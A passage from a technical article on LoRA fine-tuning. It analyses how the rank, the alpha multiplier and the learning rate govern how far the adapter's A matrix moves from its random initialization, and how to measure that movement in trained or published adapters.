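The larger start was clearly better at low learning rates, but the standard start was ahead by about two points once the learning rate was tuned. Most of Liao and Yu's sweeps are single runs, so this gap may not be reliable, but the results don't show the advantage that *The Hidden Power* reports for a large alpha. The best choice may depend on the task, since the two papers used different data and *The Hidden Power* mainly measured how well the model fitted its training distribution.

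Its benchmark comparisons are also less decisive than they appear. On the GLUE language-understanding tasks, the average score was 89.09 with a tuned alpha and 88.53 with a tuned learning rate. On Llama 2, where the gap at rank 128 was about two points, the learning-rate sweep stopped at ten times the base rate, or 2 × 10⁻⁴. He et al. found that standard LoRA with a small multiplier was still improving at 5 × 10⁻⁴ on a similar model. The longer reasoning runs compared a large alpha with only one higher learning rate, ten times the base. The higher learning rate was ahead by 0.14 points at rank 64, and the large alpha was ahead by about two points at rank 256.

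Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* and Zhang and colleagues' *The Primacy of Magnitude in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2025) are closer to Hu and colleagues' view. According to *The Hidden Power*, both found that raising alpha under Adam-like optimisers acts like raising the learning rate and the initialization scale together. A large alpha could still have a real advantage, but it would have to come from the larger initialization.

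### What a large alpha implies for A

A large alpha with a small learning rate should leave A closer to its initial value. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ move A's entries by about 2.2 times their initial standard deviation if the steps all have the same sign, and by 0.07 times if the signs are random. The equivalent run with a multiplier of 1 moves A by the same absolute amount after rescaling if A starts eight times larger. With an ordinary start and a learning rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, the entries move by about 18 and 0.56 times their initial standard deviation, respectively.

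A can move even less in reinforcement learning, where *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Even 1,000 steps in the same direction would move A by only about 11 percent. The paper trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with GRPO at rank 64, where its rule sets the multiplier to 32. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 41.28 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 29.12 for standard LoRA at the same learning rate and 23.27 at ten times that rate. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the corresponding averages were much closer, at 54.66, 53.54 and 53.06. A large alpha can therefore produce a good adapter even at a learning rate that restricts A to small movements.

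These are predictions from the learning rate. The paper's sweeps recorded losses and benchmark scores but not A's distance from A0. Even if A moves only a short distance, its response to a few input directions could change a lot, as in the earlier rank-16 example.

### Raising the multiplier with fixed learning rates

Liao and Yu varied the multiplier on Llama 3-8B at rank 8 while keeping the learning rates at 10⁻⁵ for A and 2 × 10⁻³ for B. With the standard initialization, accuracy on arithmetic problems peaked at 76.4 percent with a multiplier of 3 and fell to 72.0 percent at 12. With their much smaller A0, accuracy rose to 77.5 percent at a multiplier of 10 and was 77.3 percent at 12.

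They repeated four of the multipliers with five seeds:

| Multiplier s | Accuracy, standard A0 | Accuracy, smaller A0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.35% | 76.42% |
| 3 | 75.71% | 76.71% |
| 10 | 71.69% | 76.42% |
| 12 | 71.44% | 76.87% |

The peak at 3 disappears with more seeds, but the decline at 10 and 12 remains. Liao and Yu attribute the decline to the part of the output that passes through A0, which grows with both the multiplier and B's learning rate.

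Much of the decline came from a learning rate that was too high for the larger multiplier. Liao and Yu retuned B's learning rate at a multiplier of 12, using three seeds. With a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, the standard start recovered to 75.51 percent, about four points better than at the fixed rate. The smaller start still did better, at 76.84 percent. The learning rate could therefore compensate for most of the change in the multiplier, and the remaining difference depended on the size of A0, as the change of variables would suggest.

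While A0 dominates the output, the speed at which the output changes depends on s times B's learning rate. That product is 0.024 in Liao and Yu's run at a multiplier of 12. *The Hidden Power* recommends larger multipliers, about 90 at rank 8, but with a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ the product is only about 0.002. The output therefore changes about 13 times as fast in Liao and Yu's run, despite the smaller multiplier.

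Because A's learning rate stayed at 10⁻⁵, the limits on its displacement were the same at every multiplier. Over the roughly 1,875 steps of a three-epoch run, with Liao and Yu's starting scale, A could have moved by about 2.4 times its initial norm if every step had the same sign, or by about 6 percent if the signs were random. They didn't report the displacement at different multipliers, or measure the output through A0 again as the multiplier changed. Saving A before and after training at each multiplier would be enough to test whether its movement is as independent of the multiplier as the sign rule predicts.

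## Whether a high-rank A still spans a nearly random subspace

Chen and colleagues conclude that A behaves more like a fixed random projection as the rank grows. The obvious check is to compare the row space of a trained A with that of A0, or with a random subspace. This comparison is easy to misread at high rank, because unrelated subspaces look similar and a subspace can look unchanged even after the one direction that matters has rotated far.

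### Chance overlap rises with rank

A random r-dimensional subspace of n dimensions captures, on average, a fraction r/n of the squared length of any given direction. The subspace overlap averages this fraction over r directions, so two unrelated subspaces have an expected overlap of r/n. Their closest pair of directions is much closer than that. When r and n are large and r is at most half of n, the largest squared cosine between the subspaces tends to 4(r/n)(1 − r/n). For a layer with 4,096 inputs:

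| Rank r | Expected overlap, r/n | Largest squared cosine | Smallest angle | Expected overlap with one direction shared exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0039 | 0.016 | 83° | 0.066 |
| 64 | 0.0156 | 0.062 | 76° | 0.031 |
| 256 | 0.0625 | 0.23 | 61° | 0.066 |
| 512 | 0.125 | 0.44 | 49° | 0.127 |

Even without any learning, the expected overlap rises 32-fold between ranks 16 and 512. A raw score of 0.066 is 17 times the chance level at rank 16 but only about 5 percent above it at rank 256. At rank 512, two unrelated matrices have a pair of directions, one from each, within about 49 degrees of each other, which could easily be mistaken for a shared feature.

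Subtracting the chance level fixes most of this. The score (overlap − r/n)/(1 − r/n) is 0 for unrelated subspaces and 1 for identical ones at any rank. The subtraction is reliable because the average overlap of two random subspaces hardly varies. With 4,096 inputs, its standard deviation is about 0.0003 at all four ranks. One shared direction at rank 256 raises the overlap by only 0.0034, which is ten standard deviations but too small to see on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

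The chance level depends on the layer's input width as well as the rank. At rank 64, it is 0.005 for a GPT-3 attention layer, which has 12,288 inputs, and 0.083 for a RoBERTa-base attention layer, which has 768. Within a model, the second feed-forward matrix often has about four times as many inputs as the attention matrices, so its chance level is about a quarter of theirs. Averaging raw scores over all layers therefore combines scores with different chance levels.

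### High overlap can hide a direction that has turned

Suppose training changes A along a single input direction w, so that A = A0 + p·wᵀ, where p is a column of r numbers. Any combination of A's rows with weights orthogonal to p is the same as in A0. There are r − 1 independent combinations like this, so r − 1 dimensions of the row space don't change, and the overlap with A0 is at least (r − 1)/r. This lower limit is 0.94 at rank 16 and 0.996 at rank 256, however large the change to A is. If training changes A along k directions, the limit is (r − k)/r. The overlap score describes the learned direction itself only at rank 1.

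In the earlier gradient-flow calculation with one amplified direction, the rank-256 adapter under alpha/r ends with an overlap of about 0.998, but the single input direction that its product BA responds to has turned by about 50 degrees.

A better score weights each direction by how much the adapter uses it. The singular value decomposition writes BA as a sum of separate input-output pairs, each with a strength, its singular value. Weighting each input direction by its squared singular value gives

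weighted overlap = ‖BA·Q0ᵀ‖² / ‖BA‖²

where the rows of Q0 are an orthonormal basis for the row space of A0. This is the fraction of the adapter's squared size that lies in the input directions A could already read before training. The multiplier cancels, and the result doesn't depend on how BA is split into B and A. If BA's input directions have nothing to do with A0, the score is again r/n on average. For the rank-256 adapter above it is about 0.4, compared with 0.998 for the unweighted overlap. The weighting treats all input directions as equally common in the data. Someone with access to the data can correct for that by measuring outputs, as Liao and Yu did.

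The unweighted overlap is still useful alongside the relative displacement, because together they show whether A's movement was concentrated or spread out. At rank 256 with 4,096 inputs, the approximate overlaps are:

| Relative displacement of A | Overlap if the movement is spread evenly at random | Overlap if the movement is along one new direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.997 |
| 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.996 |
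| 1 | 0.53 | 0.996 |

If A has moved a distance equal to the norm of its initial value, A0, it can therefore have lost about half its overlap with A0 or almost none.

### GPT-3 at ranks 8 and 64

Hu and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in the original LoRA paper. They trained adapters on GPT-3 at ranks 8 and 64, ordered the input directions of each A by singular value, and measured how much the top i directions of one matrix overlapped with the top j of the other. They divided this overlap by the smaller of i and j, so the chance level is the larger of the two divided by 12,288, or at most about 0.005.

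Only the leading directions overlapped strongly. For both the query and the value projections, the two matrices shared a one-dimensional subspace with a similarity above 0.5, compared with about 0.00008 expected by chance. The 0.5 threshold is the only figure the paper states for this comparison. It shows the other values as shades in heat maps, for the 48th of the model's 96 layers and for four other layers.

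A second comparison used two rank-64 adapters trained from different random seeds. They also shared leading directions, more in the query projection than in the value projection, while two random Gaussian matrices used as a baseline shared none. Since the adapters started from different values, the shared directions must come from training, which is good evidence that a rank-64 A learns something. Zhu and colleagues later found that A matrices from different seeds look dissimilar, but this is compatible with a few shared directions because their similarity score averages over every direction.

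Hu and colleagues suggest that the remaining directions may contain mostly random noise accumulated during training. Initialization is at least as good an explanation, since A0 fills all 64 directions with noise before the first step. Comparing each adapter with its own A0 would distinguish the two explanations, but the paper doesn't do this.

The comparison between ranks also changes the multiplier s. Hu and colleagues' practice was to keep alpha fixed, which would make s eight times smaller at rank 64 than at rank 8. The size of the learned update also suggests that s was smaller at higher rank, since the Frobenius norm of the query projection's update was 6.91 at rank 4 and 3.57 at rank 64.

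Another of their measurements shows how much a chance level can matter. They projected the pretrained query matrix onto the input and output directions of the update and took the norm of what remained:

| Directions used for the projection | Rank 4 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|
| The adapter's | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| Random | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| The pretrained matrix's own leading directions | 21.67 | 37.71 |

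The random score rises 16-fold, in proportion to the rank. The adapter's score also rises, but it falls from 16 times the random score to about 6 times. Even a score well above chance doesn't prove that A has left its random subspace, because B determines the output directions. If B wrote to the pretrained matrix's leading output directions while A's input directions stayed random, the scores would be about 0.39 and 2.7, both higher than the measured scores.

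Hu and colleagues also report that the similarity between the update's top four directions and the top tenth of the pretrained matrix's directions barely exceeds 0.2. Random directions would give a similarity of 0.1, so the update slightly favours the pretrained matrix's leading directions, although Hu and colleagues interpret the result as showing that it avoids them.

### Do unused directions stay random?

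A high-rank adapter may use only a few of its available directions. Whether the others stay random depends on the optimiser. A column c of r weights defines a combination of A's rows, cᵀA. The gradient for A is s·BᵀG, so the gradient for this combination is s·(Bc)ᵀG. If the adapter does not use the combination, so that Bc is zero throughout training, plain gradient descent leaves it exactly at its random starting value. Weight decay would shrink it without changing its direction.

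This guarantee does not hold under Adam, which normalises each entry of A separately. Small differences between gradients that would otherwise cancel in the unused combination no longer cancel, so random noise in the gradient can move the unused directions too. These directions would probably still look random, but they would differ from those in A0.

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base at ranks as high as 768 on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. They measured the effective rank of the product BA, which estimates how many directions a matrix uses from how evenly its singular values are spread. At rank 768, the effective rank was consistently below 50 with alpha fixed at 8 and appeared to always exceed 100 with alpha at 2r. Full fine-tuning gave more than 400. Another appendix in the paper gives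 different figures, including an effective rank above 768, which is impossible at rank 768, so the ordering is more trustworthy than the exact values.

Most layers of RoBERTa-base take 768 inputs. At rank 768, A is square in these layers and its rows span the whole input space, so its overlap with A0, or with any other full-rank matrix of that shape, is exactly 1. The row space therefore carries no information about which input directions the adapter uses, and only the weights that B gives to those directions can show this.

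Shuttleworth and colleagues conclude that a fixed alpha prevents high-rank adapters from using their capacity, but the learning rate may be part of the explanation. In their main experiments, they kept alpha times the learning rate at 2.4 × 10⁻³. If they applied the same rule to both sets of rank-768 runs, the learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ with alpha at 8 and only 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ with alpha at 2r. Five epochs on MNLI at their batch size take about 123,000 steps. Assuming PEFT's default initialization, linear learning-rate decay and random step directions, A's relative displacement would be about 2.9 with alpha at 8 and 0.015 with alpha at 2r. A would then have moved far in the runs with low effective rank and remained almost entirely random in those with high effective rank.

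A learning-rate sweep removes some of this uncertainty. In *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank*, Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping trained two sizes of RoBERTa on three GLUE tasks at ranks from 1 to the full width of the layer, choosing the best learning rate between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻² for each configuration. The stable rank of BA (its squared Frobenius norm divided by its largest squared singular value) still grew much more slowly than the nominal rank, so the low complexity of high-rank updates is not just a result of an untuned learning rate.

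Stable rank and effective rank can differ greatly for the same matrix. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1 has a stable rank of 2, but its effective rank is about 88, or about 20 if the formula uses squared singular values. A low stable rank means that one direction dominates, but many other singular values can still be nonzero.

The extra directions often don't improve the result either. When Hu and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium to write restaurant descriptions at ranks from 1 to 1,024, the validation loss fell from 1.23 at rank 1 to 1.16 at rank 16 and stayed there up to rank 512. They had tuned some of the settings at rank 4, which may have worsened the results at higher ranks.

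All these measurements are of the product BA. In *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?*, Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) measured A itself, which is rare. They trained Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8 on 128 reasoning examples, starting A about 17 times smaller than PEFT does. After three epochs, the norm of a typical A had grown to 5.7 times its starting value. The effective rank of AAᵀ, out of a possible 8, was about 2 on mathematics problems and 1.5 on yes-or-no questions, so nearly all of A's movement had gone into one or two directions.

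The same movement would be hard to see if A had started from ordinary random values. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the relative displacement would be about 0.34 and the effective rank of AAᵀ would still be above 7, so A would look almost uniformly random despite having learned a strong direction. This only illustrates how random starting values can obscure movement, because A might move differently from a larger start, and Subedi and colleagues started A in directions taken from the data instead of random ones.

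Steele (2026) similarly found, in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, that the effective rank of the gradients stayed near 1 whatever the adapter's nominal rank. His cleanest results come from synthetic tasks, and he tested ranks only up to 32.

### The row space during training

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closest to the measurement needed in *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning*. They tracked the input and output subspaces of BA in eight Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, during training on mathematics problems. When BA has full rank r, its input subspace is the row space of A. They used Adam, PEFT's usual starting values and learning rates from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻³.

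The output subspace generally turned more than the input subspace when B started at zero, and less when A did. The matrix that starts at random values thus tends to keep its subspace better, which agrees with what Ban and Ji found at rank 8. Reinforcement learning with GRPO turned the output subspace much faster than supervised fine-tuning did at small learning rates, but the gap narrowed at larger ones. The difference appears to arise because GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each answer's reward. Adding that subtraction to supervised training on the model's own correct answers produced the same pattern.

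Two features of the measurement limit what it shows about A. The score weights all 16 directions equally, so if one learned direction turned completely, the score would fall by only 0.06. The score also compares A with its value at the fifth training step rather than with A0. At the highest learning rate, the four steps in which A has a gradient could have moved each entry by 0.02, about 1.6 times its typical starting size in a layer with 2,048 inputs. At 5 × 10⁻⁵, that movement would be under 2 percent of the starting size, so the early checkpoint is a good substitute for A0 only at the lower rates.

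These runs varied the learning rate a thousandfold but always used rank 16 and alpha 32, so they can't show what happens at rank 256 or whether the multiplier matters.

### What a frozen random A can learn

Even if A's row space stays random, this may not hurt the adapter's performance. Zhu and colleagues studied this with a linear layer and a squared-error loss. The layer has to learn a target change Δ to its weights by training only one of the two adapter matrices, while the other stays frozen at a random matrix with orthonormal rows or columns.

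With A frozen, the best B is an ordinary regression from the r numbers that A produces to the desired output change. This regression can use correlations between the inputs to make up for information that A discards. If B is frozen instead, the adapter can write only to r random output directions, and training A cannot add others. Theorem 4.3 of the paper states that as n/r grows, training only B gives a loss at least as low as training only A, with high probability.

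Zhu and colleagues illustrate the size of the advantage with inputs that vary equally in r directions and not at all in the others. A random frozen A loses nothing, because r numbers are enough to identify each input. On a square layer of width n, a random frozen B can achieve only a fraction r/n of the change. The gap is therefore proportional to 1 − r/n, which is 0.996 at rank 16 and 0.94 at rank 256 when n is 4,096.

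This factor compares training B alone with training A alone. The theorem doesn't compare either one with ordinary LoRA, which trains both, so the factor doesn't measure the benefit of leaving A random at high rank. The advantage also depends on the inputs varying more in some directions than others. If they vary equally in all n directions, a square layer can learn only r/n of the change on average whichever matrix is frozen, and the advantage disappears.

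Real inputs lie between these extremes. Zhu and colleagues' formula for the best B allows a simple intermediate case. Let Δ affect a single input direction v, let the inputs' variance along v be λ times their variance in every other direction, and write p for r/n. The share of the target change that a frozen random A can achieve, measured by the reduction in squared error, is then about

λp / (1 + (λ − 1)p)

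With 4,096 inputs, this gives:

| Variance along v relative to other directions | Rank 16 | Rank 64 | Rank 256 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 6.3% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 28% | 61% | 87% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 94% | 98.5% | 99.3% |

A trained A matrix could achieve all of this change at rank 1. A random A comes close at rank 256 when the relevant direction is prominent in the data, so A needs to move less during training. If the inputs vary no more than usual along the relevant direction, A has to learn that direction even at rank 512.

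Experiments at low rank show that freezing A can be costly. Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *CARE-LoRA*, compared ordinary LoRA with LoRA-FA, a version that keeps A at its random start to save memory. All runs in the table used rank 8 and three seeds:

| Model and tests | Ordinary LoRA | A frozen |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base, five GLUE tasks | 85.24 | 80.97 |
| T5-Base, five SuperGLUE tasks | 77.81 | 70.81 |
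| Mistral-7B, mathematics, code and instructions | 53.74 | 49.87 |

The averages combine very different results across tasks. Freezing A lowered the score by 14 points on CoLA, which tests grammatical judgement, and by 12 on COPA, which tests causal reasoning. It lowered the score by less than half a point on the sentiment task SST-2 and the question-answering task QNLI.

Both methods used the same learning rate, which probably exaggerates how much freezing A hurts performance. An adapter with a frozen A learns only through B and may need a higher rate. In Liao and Yu's experiments, training B alone did well at suitable rates. Zhu and colleagues, who report that a random A does nearly as well as a trained one, used orthonormal matrices in their comparisons. These are √3 times larger than PEFT's usual initialization of A, so the same movement of B has a larger effect.

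Zhang and colleagues' own method updates A with an approximate gradient. To avoid storing the layer's inputs, it reconstructs them for each batch from the r numbers that A produces. This pushes A's rows towards combinations of input directions that vary strongly together with the ones already in A's row space. The scores rose to 85.22 on the GLUE tasks and 78.18 on the SuperGLUE tasks, about the same as for ordinary LoRA. A rank-8 adapter therefore seems to benefit from some movement of A's row space, but the movement doesn't have to follow the exact gradient.

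Training A also changes the structure of the finished weights. Shuttleworth and colleagues looked for "intruder dimensions", prominent singular directions of a fine-tuned matrix that resemble none of the pretrained matrix's directions. In RoBERTa-base, freezing A at a random matrix with equal singular values sharply reduced their number. The researchers attribute this to the multiplication of two trained matrices, which exaggerates the strongest directions of each. If so, a trained A at these ranks no longer acts like a neutral random projection.

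None of these tests froze A at a rank of several hundred, where the calculation above predicts the smallest penalty.

### When the choice of subspace matters

If a random subspace is good enough, replacing it with a carefully chosen one should make little difference. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* tests this by initializing A with the directions in which the model's activations vary most on the training examples. Its method, PivotLoRA, also gives B a higher learning rate in the classification runs. After three epochs, it replaces A's rows with an orthonormal basis for the same row space, without changing BA.

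PivotLoRA's advantage over ordinary LoRA shrank as the amount of training data grew. On BERT-base at rank 8, PivotLoRA beat ordinary LoRA by an average of 6.9 points with 16 to 64 labelled examples and 3.2 points with 128 or 256. With the full training sets, the difference was 0.4 points, and PivotLoRA scored higher on only three of six tasks. On two larger Llama models, the advantage fell from 3.8 points at 64 examples to 0.4 at 256.

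Subedi and colleagues also measured how much of a task's between-class variation each starting subspace captured. A random subspace captures r/n of it on average, which is about 1 percent for BERT-base at rank 8. The chosen subspace captured 84 percent on AG News, a news-topic task, and 29 percent on RTE, an inference task. With 64 examples, the gain over ordinary LoRA was 19.4 points on AG News and 1.8 points on RTE. Across seven tasks, the correlation between the captured share and the gain was 0.93.

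Some of the gain comes from other causes. On three of these tasks, the average gain at 64 examples fell from 15.4 points with shared learning rates to 4.5 after a learning-rate sweep. A control with random directions and PivotLoRA's learning-rate scheme did far worse than the chosen directions, scoring 44 percent instead of 75 on AG News, but the two starts differed in size as well as direction. The classification code stored A in transposed form, which made the ordinary random start about ten times larger than PEFT's and 70 times larger than PivotLoRA's. Subedi and colleagues also compared PivotLoRA with LoRA using the standard start, and PivotLoRA won in 28 of 30 settings. One ablation kept the size of A0 fixed while changing its directions, but it compared data-derived starts only with each other, not with a random one. Directions taken from all the tokens in the training examples beat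 those taken only from the position BERT uses for classification, by about 3 points on AG News and 2 on SST-2.

The main comparison in these experiments used rank 8. A higher rank reduces the possible advantage of a chosen subspace over a random one. At rank 256, a random subspace captures a third of the variation between classes in a layer with 768 inputs. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, it captures only 6 percent at the same rank, so the choice of subspace could still matter there.

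*Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) studies the question theoretically, for reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers. It bounds the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning after each step by a quantity that depends on A0 only through the largest singular value of I − A0ᵀA0. Any A0 with orthonormal rows gives the smallest possible value, 1, so the bound is the same whichever subspace those rows span. With s at 1, PEFT's default initialization has no squared singular value near 2, so it also gives exactly 1, and the bound is no tighter for orthonormal rows than for the default.

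A bound that doesn't account for direction can't show that direction is unimportant. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) points out that an adapter that starts in the best subspace can skip the initial search for it and converge much faster. Nobody knows that subspace before training, so practical methods estimate it from the pretrained weights or from early gradients. This argument is about speed, so it is compatible with the finding that the advantage of a chosen subspace fades when there is enough data, because a trainable A can learn the missing directions.

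### The missing experiment

No published study appears to measure how far A moves from A0, or how much their row spaces overlap, over a grid of ranks and multipliers. Existing studies either vary the learning rate at one rank or vary the rank and measure only the product BA.

The experiment would be fairly small. The three scaling rules are just different routes through the same grid. With alpha at 16 for standard LoRA and rsLoRA, and ranks of 1, 16 and 256, all three rules together need only six combinations:

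| Rank | Multipliers to test | Rules that use them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | alpha/r and alpha/√r |
| 1 | 1 | Constant |
| 16 | 1 | alpha/r and constant |
| 16 | 4 | alpha/√r |
| 256 | 0.0625 | alpha/r |
| 256 | 1 | alpha/√r and constant |

Six learning rates and three seeds for each combination would make 108 runs, which is practical on a model with about a billion parameters. The range of learning rates has to be wide enough that the best one is never the lowest or highest tested. Each run should save A0 and several later checkpoints so that the runs can be compared at the same learning rate, at the best learning rate and at the same training loss. Based on earlier calculations, these comparisons could give different answers.

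The useful measurements at each checkpoint are A's relative displacement, its overlap with A0 minus the overlap expected by chance, the weighted overlap, and the share of the output that passes through A's updates. A control run with A frozen would show whether training A improves the model at that rank. A second control run on the same data with a different A0 would show which of the final directions come from the task, as in Hu and colleagues' comparison of seeds.

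Training and the saved matrices both need 32-bit precision. A typical entry of A0 is about 0.009 in a layer with 4,096 inputs. Near that value, adjacent numbers in the common 16-bit format bfloat16 are about 6 × 10⁻⁵ apart. An entry changed by 2 × 10⁻⁵ would round back to its old value, and A would appear frozen because of the number format.

Such a grid could test the theory for Adam. The theory predicts that, at the best learning rate, A's relative displacement falls as rank increases under a constant multiplier or alpha/√r, but not under alpha/r. If the weighted overlap at rank 256 stayed near 1 under all three rules, A would act as a fixed random projection. If the weighted overlap fell while the unweighted overlap stayed high, most of A's row space would still be random, but the adapter would mainly use directions it had learned.

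## Testing a finished adapter when its starting values are unknown

Most people who study a published adapter have only its files, so they can't calculate A's relative displacement, which requires the starting values A0. They can still compare A with a standard random initialization. This is often enough to show that A has moved, but it can't show that A has learned nothing.

### What the files contain

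An adapter needs a file of weights and a configuration file, adapter_config.json, before a program can load it, according to Hugging Face. For version 0.20.0 of PEFT, Hugging Face's LoRA page lists these configuration fields:

| Information | Field |
|---|---|
| Rank | r, with exceptions for individual layers in rank_pattern |
| Alpha | lora_alpha, with exceptions in alpha_pattern |
| Whether the multiplier is alpha/r or alpha/√r | use_rslora |
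| Type of starting values | init_lora_weights |
| Pretrained model | base_model_name_or_path and revision |
| Seed, A0, learning rate, number of steps, optimiser, weight decay | None |

An adapter's configuration doesn't record the optimiser. This matters because PEFT offers both LoRA-FA, which freezes A, and LoRA+, which gives A and B different learning rates, as optimisers rather than configuration settings. Two adapters could therefore have identical configurations even if A was frozen in one and heavily trained in the other. Folders saved by Hugging Face's training program often include training_args.bin, which does contain the learning rate and seed.

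The weights file doesn't include the multiplier s, according to a comment in Hugging Face's *test initialization*, a copy of PEFT's test code. Software has to compute it from the configuration. For example, vLLM's *peft helper*, part of a program for running language models, uses lora_alpha, r and use_rslora. Anyone comparing adapters has to do the same, because the change to the model is s·BA. Overlooking use_rslora when it is enabled makes the multiplier too small by a factor of √r, which is 4 at rank 16 and 16 at rank 256.

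Differences in alpha can matter even more. At rank 256, the same BA would change the model 256 times as much under the large-alpha rule in *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* as under standard LoRA with an alpha of 16.

The multiplier can also vary between layers. EVA, a PEFT option that sets A's starting directions from the data, redistributes rank among layers and by default adjusts their multipliers to match. Hugging Face's *Helper methods* also describes a way to rescale the multiplier temporarily while the model runs, so the value in use may differ from the configured one.

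### Comparing A with the standard start

The following tests apply to adapters that start from PEFT's default initialization, in which every entry of A0 lies between −1/√n and 1/√n. PyTorch's fine-tuning library uses the same default.

The most sensitive test is to look for entries outside that range. If A started this way, any such entry must have moved, unless the excess is small enough to be a rounding error in a 16-bit file. With 4,096 inputs, the limit is 0.0156. If every entry of a rank-16 A moved by 10⁻⁴, roughly one Adam step at a common learning rate, about 210 of the 65,536 entries would be outside the range.

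The share of entries outside the range also gives a rough estimate of how far A has moved. If the movements are roughly Gaussian and unrelated to the starting values, then

relative displacement of A ≈ 4.3 × share of entries outside the range

A share of 1 percent suggests a displacement of about 4 percent. The estimate is somewhat low if the movement is concentrated in a few input directions.

PEFT's own tests use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the whole distribution of A's entries with that of uniform random numbers. They take the range of those numbers from A itself, so they wouldn't detect whether A had shrunk or grown. Fixing the range at ±1/√n instead would let a test of a finished adapter detect such a change.

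The starting norm of A should be close to √(r/3). With 4,096 inputs, random initialization makes it vary by only about 0.2 percent at rank 16 and 0.04 percent at rank 256. But movement at right angles to the starting matrix A0 raises the norm slowly, so A has to move by about 10 percent of its starting norm at rank 16, or 5 percent at rank 256, before the change stands out from this variation.

The singular values of A add information about the pattern of movement. For an untouched A they should lie between about 0.577·(1 − √(r/n)) and 0.577·(1 + √(r/n)), where 0.577 is 1/√3. This follows from the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the singular values of large random matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs:

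| Rank | Expected norm of A0 | Singular values of A0 | Growth needed for one direction to stand out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2.31 | 0.54 to 0.61 | 4.1 times |
| 64 | 4.62 | 0.51 to 0.65 | 3.0 times |
| 256 | 9.24 | 0.43 to 0.72 | 2.2 times |
| 512 | 13.06 | 0.37 to 0.78 | 2.0 times |

Movement spread evenly over all input directions pushes the whole range outwards. At rank 256, a relative displacement of 0.35 would change the range to about 0.46 to 0.76. A large enough movement concentrated in one direction can instead push a single value out of the range.

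### How much amplification the singular values can show

Suppose training has multiplied A's response to one input direction v by a growth factor g (cosh θ in the gradient-flow calculation). Statisticians study an equivalent problem, the spiked covariance model. They take samples of many variables whose variance is the same in every direction except a few, and ask when the largest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix reveals one of the exceptions. Here each row of A is a sample of n variables, and the variance along v is g² times the variance in other directions. With r samples, v separates from the random spread only if

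g² > 1 + √(n/r)

The last column of the table gives the square root of this limit.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, first proved a threshold of this kind. Their theorem covers complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as variables, and they only conjectured that the same threshold holds for real data. A LoRA matrix has real entries and far fewer rows than columns. While that paper was still a preprint, Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved the version needed here, which allows real, non-Gaussian entries and more variables than samples. If several directions exceed the threshold, each produces a separate eigenvalue, a result that *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model* (2008)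 restates.

The threshold for detecting a growth factor g falls as rank rises, because the amplified direction adds about (g² − 1)·r/(3n) to one squared singular value. This addition grows in proportion to r, while the random spread grows only as √r.

Baik and Silverstein's theorem also gives the position of a value that separates:

(largest singular value of A)² ≈ (r/(3n))·(g² + (n/r)·g²/(g² − 1))

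Applying this to the four adapters that reached the same achieved change, D = 0.1, under gradient flow gives:

| Rule and rank | Growth in A's response to v | Growth needed | Largest singular value of A | Upper limit for A0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha/r, rank 16 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| alpha/r, rank 256 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 1.40 | 0.72 |
| alpha/√r, rank 16 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| alpha/√r, rank 256 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

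The learned direction is obvious in the rank-256 adapter under alpha/r. In both rsLoRA adapters, it is barely above the threshold, and its singular value is almost indistinguishable from the random ones. A high-rank A can therefore look random even when its response to an important direction has more than doubled.

A higher rank doesn't help with the rsLoRA adapters, because the threshold and the square of the growth they need both fall roughly as 1/√r.

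The entry test would still show that the rank-256 rsLoRA adapter had moved. If v is spread over many inputs, about 4,000 of A's roughly one million entries would be outside the standard range, but they wouldn't reveal the direction of the movement.

Singular values are even less informative about directions that training has suppressed. Baik and Silverstein show that when variables outnumber samples, a direction with unusually low variance has no effect on the limiting eigenvalues. An adapter could therefore learn to ignore an input direction completely without noticeably changing the singular values of A.

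These theorems describe very large matrices, so the thresholds are approximate, especially at rank 16. For a simulation with 1,000 samples of 2,000 variables, Baik and Silverstein predicted a largest eigenvalue of 6.67 and observed 6.40 with Gaussian data and 6.73 with entries of plus or minus 1. The calculation also assumes that v doesn't depend on A0.

### Causes of false readings

If A had a non-standard start, it can fail every test even if training never changed it. PEFT's Gaussian option gives the entries a standard deviation of 1/r, so the expected norm is √(n/r). At rank 16 with 4,096 inputs, that is 16, compared with 2.31 for the standard uniform start. Near rank 111, the two starts have the same expected norm, but about 8 percent of the Gaussian entries are outside the uniform range. The formula above would wrongly convert this into a displacement of 36 percent.

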